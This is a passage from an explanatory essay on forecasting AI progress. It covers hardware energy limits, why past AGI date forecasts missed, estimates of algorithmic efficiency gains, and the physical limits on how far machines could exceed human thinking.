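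Ho and colleagues calculated their minimum energy per operation from the energy of switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. They assumed that chips stay near room temperature, work with 4-bit numbers and discard the energy of each bit. They also assumed that each transistor switch uses 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules and that one operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches. Those ranges alone give 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule. Including the energy of charging wires lowers the central estimate to 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

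They also give figures that support Cannell's emphasis on moving data. A 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules. Sending a single bit across a chip takes four times that, and fetching one 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much as the operation.

The paper puts its ceiling at roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. That figure follows if each 16-bit operation on an H100 counts as 16 operations at 4 bits, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. Real chips don't gain that much from lower precision. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip, announced in 2024, performs about 9 × 10^12 4-bit operations per joule, which is still about 500 times below the ceiling. At 16 bits, it performs 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100. The paper cites a doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips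 would reach the ceiling around mid-century.

This leaves much more room for improvement than Cannell expected. In 2022 he thought the energy efficiency of chips would improve less than tenfold in practice. It improved roughly threefold at 16 bits between Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and the B200, which is consistent with his forecast. But if Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, and the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, chips could become about 100 times as efficient as the brain without any exotic technology.

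### Reversible, analog and optical machines

A reversible computer avoids erasing information, so it can recover most of the energy in its signals. Physicists have tested parts of the theory. In 2012 a team in Lyon erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead and measured heat close to the Landauer limit, but the slowest and most efficient erasures took tens of seconds. In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a small 4-bit processor made of superconducting circuits that change state gradually to save energy. It used about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switch at 4.2 kelvin, which is below the Landauer limit at room temperature but about 35 times the limit at 4.2 kelvin. The researchers estimated that such circuits would still be about 80 times as efficient as conventional ones, including the energy used for refrigeration.

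No reversible computer runs anything like a modern AI model. Cannell expects such machines to be larger and slower, and very sensitive to noise. Frank, who is much keener on them, agrees that researchers still have to prove them practical.

Analog chips are closer to use. They do arithmetic with continuous currents or voltages, as synapses do. The research designs that Cannell reviewed, some measured and some only projected, mostly used around 10^-14 joules per operation at less than 8 bits of precision. The most efficient came near 10^-15 joules, but at less than 4 bits. If these designs work as well in full-scale products, they would match or beat the brain's 2 × 10^-14 joules.

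Light can carry data with very little loss over distance, but converting electrical signals into light and back takes a lot of energy. Cannell cited an optical link that used 5 × 10^-12 joules per bit, so it saved energy over wires only beyond about 5 centimetres. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post pointed to a design study from Berkeley that projected, but did not measure, a figure of 10^-15 joules per bit. By Cannell's own wire figures, that would reduce the break-even distance to less than a tenth of a millimetre.

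### Algorithms and electricity bills

Even if the brain's parts are close to the best possible, they could still be carrying out a wasteful method. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies four-digit numbers with far less energy than a person does. Cannell accepted this for arithmetic. He limited his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and excluded methods that people learn from their culture, including those they use to discover physical theories or design AI. This is a large exclusion because those abilities would matter most to an AI trying to improve itself.

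Cannell's main evidence for the rest of his case was that engineers and evolution had arrived at similar networks, and that people recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves neurons time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. He admitted that this part was "softer and less quantitative". Yudkowsky argued that a chip can do a billion sequential steps in a second, so it can use methods that a brain is too slow for. Cannell replied that a chip working one step at a time leaves almost all of its transistors idle. That is a good argument against a purely serial AI, but a machine could work mostly in parallel and still use long chains of steps where they help.

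Energy may not be the constraint that matters. In the prize discussion, Byrnes supposed that an AI as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour to run, which is less than the minimum wage in much of the United States. Cannell largely agreed, except for robots, which have to carry their own power supply. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made the same objection about size, arguing that an AI could build itself a brain as big as a factory. Cannell never claimed otherwise, and he too expected machines to outcompete people through scale, speed and power.

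## Why the forecast dates missed

Bremermann's limit came without a date. The other forecasters all gave one, and by December 2026 there was enough history to judge most of them, at least provisionally:

| Forecast | Computing required | Expected hardware growth | Predicted date | Direction of error | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About 10^12 operations per second | Thousandfold cheaper in ten years | 1986 | Too early | Missed by at least 40 years |
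| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | Doubling every 1.5 to 2 years | 2028 | Hardware date too late | Open, looks good |
| Moravec, 1999 | 10^14 operations per second | Faster than in 1988 | 2040 | Probably too late | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | Doubling every year | 2029 | Hardware date too early | Open, looks good |
| Legg, 2009 | None given | Continued exponential growth | 2028, on average | Unclear | Open, looks good for "Minimal AGI" |
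| Dettmers, 2015 | 10^21 FLOP/s | Doubling every three years | 2078 or later | Probably too late | Open, requirement looks far too high |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 10^35 FLOP to train | Price halving every 2.5 years | 2052 (median) | Probably too late | Open, moved to 2040 in 2022 |
| Cannell, 2023 | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to train | Less than tenfold better energy efficiency | Singularity around 2048 | Possibly too late | Open |
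| Dettmers, 2025 | None given | Scaling ends in one or two years | Never | Too pessimistic so far | No plateau after one year |

The forecasts missed in both directions. Moravec's 1976 date was at least 40 years too early, while Dettmers's and Cotra's dates were probably decades too late. The hardware forecasts were also mixed, since cheap computers reached Moravec's 1988 figure about ten years earlier than he predicted but fell short of Kurzweil's. No simple correction, such as adding twenty years to every date, would have fixed all the forecasts.

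Between 1976 and 2015, the highest of these estimates of the brain's computing power rose by a factor of a billion. Some of the increase came from newer neuroscience, but much came from different decisions about what to count.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

In 2021 Yudkowsky offered an explanation that covers errors in both directions. The date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building intelligence, and how much computing they need at that level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI arrives in the first year t when

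C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the computing available, K is the state of knowledge, and R is the computing required given that knowledge. A forecaster can read C off a graph. K is much harder to measure, and R is a function about which, in Yudkowsky's words, "we know almost nothing".

The brain is only one data point, and evolution produced it by methods very unlike engineering. Yudkowsky compared computing power with electrical power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That forecast is clearly absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought a forecast based on the brain's computing power would seem just as absurd if people knew how brains and future AIs use computation. The analogy is a little unfair, because AI has measurably improved with more computing, while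 supplying more watts does nothing by itself.

Knowledge mostly accumulates, so R should fall over time. Yudkowsky concluded that an estimate based on current methods will usually be too high. He described a scale from repeating the whole of evolution, at about 10^43 operations, down to the computing a single brain uses. People who knew nothing about intelligence would have to start near the top. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections, had already lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected further reductions, though nobody could predict when.

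The argument fits the cases well. Moravec's computing power arrived in 2003, but researchers didn't yet know what to do with it. Dettmers set R at the computing power needed to imitate neurons in detail, and language models became much more capable without doing so. Cotra included a requirement that fell over time, but had little evidence for how fast it would fall. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) quotes her expectation that the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, around 2025, because data, testing or regulation might cause delays even when the computing was affordable. So far her early probabilities look too low instead.

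An explanation that fits errors in both directions is not much help to someone making a forecast. If Yudkowsky had told Moravec in 1988 that his computing requirement was too high, Moravec would have moved his date earlier. That would have been a mistake if the date was 2010, as Yudkowsky's essay says. Yudkowsky attributed this objection to an imaginary Open Philanthropy and admitted that it had some weight. He answered that Moravec should have said "I don't know".

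His more specific guesses from 2021 were less accurate. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has run exactly that test, but later transformer models went far beyond GPT-3 with networks much smaller than a brain. He also doubted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, would lead to much progress. They became common, and the design helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train a strong model with relatively little computing. This supports his general point that people find more efficient methods, but this one didn't require a new paradigm.

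### Could anyone measure the trend?

The most serious reply to Yudkowsky is that knowledge may grow steadily and the computing requirement may fall steadily with it. A forecaster could then measure the combined effect without understanding either, much as Kurzweil plotted computing prices without knowing how to design a chip.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, defended the focus on computing in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that a forecast should include computing, labour and time, but that computing deserves the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. Growth in computing also makes many software advances possible, he said. Vanessa Kosoy objected that labour determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are, so even a constant number of researchers would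 keep making progress.

Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that the trend might be smooth anyway because each algorithm works well over a certain range of computing power and then stops improving much. When researchers get more computing power than the old method can use, they look for a method that can use it, and usually find one fairly soon. Kosoy asked why very different algorithms should all lie on one smooth curve, and nobody in the discussion had a complete answer.

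The evidence since then mostly favours the reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Loss had fallen over time at Anthropic and at OpenAI, whose chief scientist had published a similar curve a month earlier. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

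A measurable trend can still change pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models. A straight-line extrapolation made in 2023 would have underestimated progress within two years.

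Progress may have sped up again in 2026. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure properly.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the measure. Forecasters can still predict when a model will reach a particular score, but it is harder to say when the score will amount to human-level AI.

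### How much an error matters

If the estimated requirement is wrong by some factor, the date moves by

shift in years = log10(error) / log10(yearly growth)

The faster computing grows, the less a mistake about the requirement matters:

| Growth in computing | Shift from a 10-fold error | Shift from a 1,000-fold error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2.4-fold a year, roughly Cotra's average | 2.6 years | 8 years |
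| Tenfold a year | 1 year | 3 years |

The top row roughly matches the growth in hardware alone in the era of Moravec and Kurzweil. The bottom row is close to the growth in effective compute that Epoch's data implied for the early 2020s. At that rate, even Dettmers's 50,000-fold overcount would delay a forecast by less than five years.

Errors in the growth rate move a forecast date more than errors in the compute requirement do, especially over a gap as large as Cotra's. Assuming tenfold annual growth instead of 2.4-fold would have brought her date forward by about 20 years. She would have had to lower the requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude to move the date as far. She and Carlsmith had put most of their effort into estimating the brain's computation, which mattered less for the date than the growth rate did.

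This assumes that growth continues. If limits on power or money stopped growth just short of the requirement, a tenfold error could mean a delay of decades.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute newer methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet's performance in image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra relied mainly on this study.

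Language models seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the computing needed by a factor of 22,000 over about a decade, or nearly threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a reduction of about sixfold a year.

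MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. For each score, the author fitted a line to the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached it with the least training compute so far. On a weighted average of these lines, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 60-fold a year, while the median was 16-fold. The lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the average is fragile. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

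The 60-fold figure measures how quickly others can match an existing ability, which is easier than creating a new one. A small model can learn from a larger one's output, and its developers know that the goal is possible. The figure also covers only training compute, leaving out the test-time compute that reasoning models use. It is useful for predicting how fast AI will spread, but not when the first AGI will arrive.

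More fundamentally, an algorithm's advantage can depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small language models to measure each one's contribution. Together, the changes they tested saved less than a factor of ten in compute at small scale. Adding estimates from other studies brought the saving to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

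They found that most of the missing progress came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a low standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At the typical training budgets of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. By extrapolating to 2023 budgets and including DeepMind's 2022 finding about how much data to use, they could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and the DeepMind finding accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is a long one, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

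Yudkowsky proposed a test of Cotra's assumption that algorithms halved the computing needed every two or three years. If that were so, he argued, methods from before 2017 should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its computing. The LSTM results suggest that he was right to doubt this, because the average included one very large jump.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the design. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of improvement against that baseline is zero.

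Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that core learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction about data, have become perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018. That is about 30% a year, also the rate Cotra assumed for all algorithmic progress. Her number may have been reasonable for this narrow category, but it was too low for her forecast because better data, new kinds of training and the transformer's growing advantage also reduce the computing needed for a given ability.

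Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a saving of about 600-fold. He suggests that it might break down as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

The split is only a guess, but if it is roughly right, better data helped more than better learning algorithms did. Without the hardware improvements, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

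| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | About 1.3-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet at image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, from identified improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, from past models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
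| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | About 6-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Progress in hardware and progress in algorithms are less separate than the usual calculations assume. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago used a small version of GPT-2 to test several improvements that work at any scale. Together, these gave only a 3.5-fold gain, compared with 10- to 50-fold gains from advances that need a lot of computing before they show much benefit. If growth in computing stopped, progress in algorithms would probably slow too. Forecasters who multiply the two rates of progress and extend both for decades overlook this.

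### What Claude's training budget implies

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Fable, may have used more.

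An increase from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations to 10^26 in six years is about 330-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI had estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so either the largest runs were elsewhere or outsiders had overestimated their compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimated it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited algorithms with much of the recent improvement and believed that Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors.

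At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. Training a Claude model took at most about 100 times as many, or 10^26. At Dettmers's 2015 estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 10^26 operations in about 28 hours. It is hard to believe that a day of one brain's computing could train a model to do a skilled programmer's work, so this is further evidence that Dettmers's estimate was far too high.

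Cannell's range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for training a human-level AI looks much better. The best Claude models of 2026 were not human-level at everything, and some of them may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. But they were close enough to make his range plausible, though few people would have called it that in 2020.

Cotra's anchors are harder to judge because she stated them in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2026, 10^26 operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 with 2020 algorithms. At sixfold a year, they would be equivalent to 5 × 10^30. Both figures fall between her lifetime anchor of 10^28 and her short-horizon anchor of 10^31. At 16-fold a year, the low end of the catch-up estimates, the figure would be about 2 × 10^33, well past the short-horizon anchor.

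The disclosure therefore shows that 10^31 and 10^35 were badly misleading as estimates of how many operations a company would have to perform, but not that Cotra's requirement was wrong. It isn't clear that 5 × 10^30 operations with 2020 methods would have produced anything like a 2026 Claude, and the expense makes it unlikely that anyone will test this.

Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a count of the operations in the final training run doesn't include those experiments.

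### Did other forecasters do better?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of past predictions, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Predictors most often chose dates 15 to 25 years away.

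Yudkowsky cites a similar pattern called Platt's law, after Charles Platt, which holds that people always expect AI in about 30 years. Kurzweil's forecast date of 2029 was 30 years after his 1999 book, and Cotra's 2020 report pointed to about 2050. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how well the data fit this law. The pattern is still a reason for caution about Kurzweil's forecast, because if someone predicts every year that AI is 30 years away, one of those predictions will eventually be right, whatever the reasoning behind it.

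Karnofsky also argued that Moravec deserved more credit than Yudkowsky gave him. The common view in 1988 was that AI was far off and could be ignored, and Karnofsky found even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive by comparison. His case is stronger if Moravec's forecast is taken to be 2028, which is the fairer reading of the book.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. When asked about automating every occupation, the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions should have similar answers, so a gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

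People with good forecasting records were also too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who had done unusually well on earlier questions about world events, gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

If AGI arrives around 2030, the forecasts by Moravec (in 1988), Kurzweil and Legg will have been more than a decade closer than the 2023 survey, despite being made long before it. Cotra's forecast of 2052 will have been slightly further off than the survey. That would be weak support for using hardware to forecast AI, since the three closer forecasts weren't independent and the same method had also led Moravec to predict 1986. Yudkowsky had rejected the method but also expected AI fairly soon. According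 to Astral Codex Ten, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Over short periods, extending a trend in what AI can do has worked better than any of these methods. When Kwa, West and colleagues published METR's time horizons in March 2025, the longest was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach 27 hours in about December 2027. METR reported a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, 13 months earlier than that, though on a new set of tasks. This error was much smaller than most of those in the table of hardware forecasts.

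Moravec couldn't have extrapolated a trend in time horizons in 1988, because no AI system could then do enough of a programmer's work to provide a first data point. Even in 2026, forecasters who extrapolated METR's trend had to decide for themselves which time horizon would count as AGI.

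## How far beyond human level physics allows

A trend such as METR's doesn't show where progress will stop. Physics sets some outer limits on how far machines could surpass people, and the easiest to calculate comes from electrical power.

### What a gigawatt can run

The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts and has the peak speed of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so one gigawatt at the same efficiency gives

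(1.475 × 10^6 × 10^15) / 1.246 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

By Dettmers's 2015 estimate, that is roughly one human brain. By Carlsmith's, it is somewhere between 12,000 and 120 million. The same gigawatt could do far more with better chips:

| Efficiency | Operations per second | Brains at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 120 million | 1.2 million | 12,000 |
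| Floor for conventional chips | 4.7 × 10^24 | 470 billion | 4.7 billion | 47 million |
| Landauer limit, erasing 16 bits per operation | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^11 |

The top row uses peak speeds, which chips rarely reach. The power figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Colossus 2 only 946 megawatts, and about 80% of such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power a site needs. These errors are all small compared with the 10,000-fold range for the brain.

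The middle row uses the minimum energy per operation that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated, and it is about 4,000 times the top row. Better chips account for a factor of about 500. The rest comes from switching to 4-bit numbers and assuming that all the power goes into the chips. In today's AI data centres, GPUs use only about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

At Carlsmith's central estimate, Colossus 2 needs about 850 watts to match one brain, over 40 times what the brain uses. If conventional chips reached their efficiency limit, a fifth of a watt would be enough. At the 40% annual improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 500-fold gain would take about 18 years. The next few years will bring a much smaller gain. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a two-gigawatt site in Texas,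 due in late 2028, should have the computing power of 4.2 million H100s. Per gigawatt, that is slightly less than twice the computing power of Colossus 2.

These figures imply limits on how many human-sized minds a gigawatt could run, and how fast. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one mind and the software exists, the data centre could run 1.2 million minds at human speed. It could instead run 1,200 minds a thousand times faster, each doing 50 years of thinking in 18 days. In practice, speed and number don't trade off this evenly, because a chip serving one fast user spends most of its time waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

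Estimates based on existing models are more concrete than those based on brains. Cotra estimates that a leading 2026 model uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s at human reading speed. If a gigawatt data centre achieved 10% of its peak speed, it could run about 60 million copies.

None of this determines how good the thinking would be. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov, and Kasparov won. A million copies of a competent engineer could do a great deal of work but might never have the idea that one exceptional engineer would. A company could also use the extra computing for a larger network or longer thinking, both of which have improved models in the past. Experiments, rather than physics, would have to show how much they would improve a model that already matched people.

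### A heat budget for the Earth

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, so the planet's climate sets a limit of its own. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth intercepts it over a disc of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres and absorbs about 70%:

1,361 × (1.28 × 10^14) × 0.7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 watts

Adding 1% to this would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 °C, because it would have about 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A budget of 0.1%, which is 1.2 × 10^14 watts or 120,000 gigawatts, would cause roughly 0.2 °C of warming. That budget is about six times as much power as people now use for all purposes.

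Data centres use far less power than the Earth absorbs from sunlight. The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. The 2030 figure is an average of 108 gigawatts, about a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the 0.1% budget would support 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is 140 billion brain-equivalents, or about 17 for every person alive. If conventional chips reached their efficiency limit, the budget would support about 70,000 per person. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation makes both per-person figures uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction.

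The heat budget applies mainly to nuclear, fusion and fossil power. Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed most of the same sunlight. Computers in space add no heat to the Earth, and the Sun gives off about three billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs. The heat budget limits conventional computing on the Earth's surface to speeds far below that of Lloyd's ultimate laptop, but it doesn't limit what machines could eventually do elsewhere.

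### Signals and distance

The fastest nerves carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two million times faster. A machine can therefore be much larger than a brain and still pass messages across itself just as quickly, but its parts also work much faster, so the same delay is longer relative to each step they perform.

Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, worked out what this means for computers up to the size of planets. The lecture notes *Matrioshka Brains* give the ratio Sandberg used to measure how well such a machine holds together:

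S = size / (time for one processing step × signal speed)

When S is about 1 or less, a signal can cross the whole machine in one step, and the machine can act as a unit. When S is large, each part completes many steps before a signal from the others reaches it.

| Machine | Distance | One-way delay | Processing step | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 centimetres | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
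| Chip | 1 centimetre | 0.3 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Data-centre building | 300 metres | 1.5 microseconds | 1 nanosecond | 1,500 |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 kilometres | 0.1 seconds | 1 nanosecond | 100 million |

(Signals on a chip travel more slowly than in fibre, at around a tenth of the speed of light.)

For a mind running a million times faster than a person's, a message across the building would seem to take a second and a half. A message to the other side of the Earth would seem to take 28 hours, and the reply another 28. Such a mind could not sustain a train of thought if every step needed information from the other side of the Earth.

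A planet-sized mind could still act as a unit, though much more slowly than its parts. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018) calculates that a network using light for communication could combine information across a large data centre a million times per second, and across the surface of the Earth four times per second. Four times per second is also the pace of the theta rhythm, one of the slow waves that coordinate activity across the human cortex, so a mind as big as the Earth could deliberate as a whole at something like human speed. Between each round of global communication and the next, its local parts could do almost three days of human thinking if they ran at a million times human speed, or most of a year's worth at a hundred million times.

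Sandberg concluded that very large minds would need a hierarchy. Small groups of components would work closely together and exchange summaries with other groups less often, as the offices of a multinational company do. Such a mind might be less unified than a person's, and it's debatable whether it would be one mind or a society of minds.

Wiring is also a problem. Zeus, one of the machines Sandberg designed on paper, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of diamond-like material. Only 1% of its connections are long-range, but optical links still take up more than 99.9% of its volume. The processors and memory form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick at the surface.

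Heat also limits how large a machine can be. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a sphere that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. If it produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain, it would melt if its radius exceeded about 2 kilometres. At the power density he assumes for present-day processors, the limit is 29 centimetres. Pumping coolant through the machine allows it to be larger, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the distances that signals must travel.

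In Sandberg's model, running a reversible computer at 3% of full speed cuts its heat a thousandfold, so its radius can be a thousand times larger. Its volume is then a billion times larger, and although each part runs about 30 times slower, the whole machine does about 30 million times as much computing. The largest machines would therefore be slower and more loosely connected than the fastest ones, which would be small and hot.

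Signal delays already affect AI training. Training proceeds in steps, each of which needs the results of the one before. More chips can share the work within a step, but they can't eliminate the time signals take to travel between them. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data would start to hold back training runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, with a "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31. Processing more examples in each step might raise both limits, because the run would need fewer steps. Distance alone doesn't rule out large runs, since Epoch has also sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

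### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some problems get harder much faster than computers improve. A millionfold increase in computing extends one of Bremermann's exhaustive searches over yes-or-no choices by only

log2(10^6) ≈ 20 bits

Encryption keys are a practical example. Suppose a computer could test one key per operation, which is generous. In a year, a 2026 gigawatt data centre could try every 95-bit key, and one with chips at the conventional floor could try every 107-bit key. Using the Earth's whole 0.1% heat budget, such chips could try every 124-bit key in a year. At that rate, trying every 128-bit key would take 19 years, and trying every 256-bit key would take over 10^39 years. A quantum computer would need roughly the square root of the number of steps, which is still 2^128 for a 256-bit key.

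Extra computing helps much more with other problems. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, a millionfold increase in computing makes it possible to solve a problem 100 times as large.

Prediction runs into a similar limit in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at ε and doubles every τ days, it reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, after

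T = τ × log2(Δ/ε)

Errors in large-scale weather patterns double in roughly two days, so measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only 20 doubling times, or 40 days at best. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because errors in small features such as single storm clouds grow within hours and then spread to the larger patterns. A faster computer alone wouldn't achieve even this, because someone would still have to take the measurements.

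People face these limits as well. Many scheduling and routing problems are NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that brains can only approximately solve small instances of them, and that quantum effects are very unlikely to give brains a dramatic advantage. So hard problems don't prevent machines from overtaking people, but they do mean that a machine with a million times the computing power won't be a million times better at everything.

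As the Go programs showed, though, better methods often avoid the hard version of a problem. A protein chain, for example, could fold into far more shapes than any computer could check. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had already measured, and it predicts the shape without searching through the alternatives. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* notes that AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize for it. Natural proteins are also easier to predict than arbitrary chains, because evolution tended to keep proteins that fold reliably.

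Arguments from computational difficulty are weaker than they look when solving the exact problem is only one way to reach the goal. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message can look for a mistake in the software instead of trying to work out the key. According to 80,000 Hours, AI has found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades. Similarly, a person who can't predict next month's storms can still build a strong roof. But this only helps when a shortcut exists, and cryptographers design good ciphers to have none.

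AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work. For many questions nobody has collected the data yet, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast the researchers think. If thinking makes up a fraction p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

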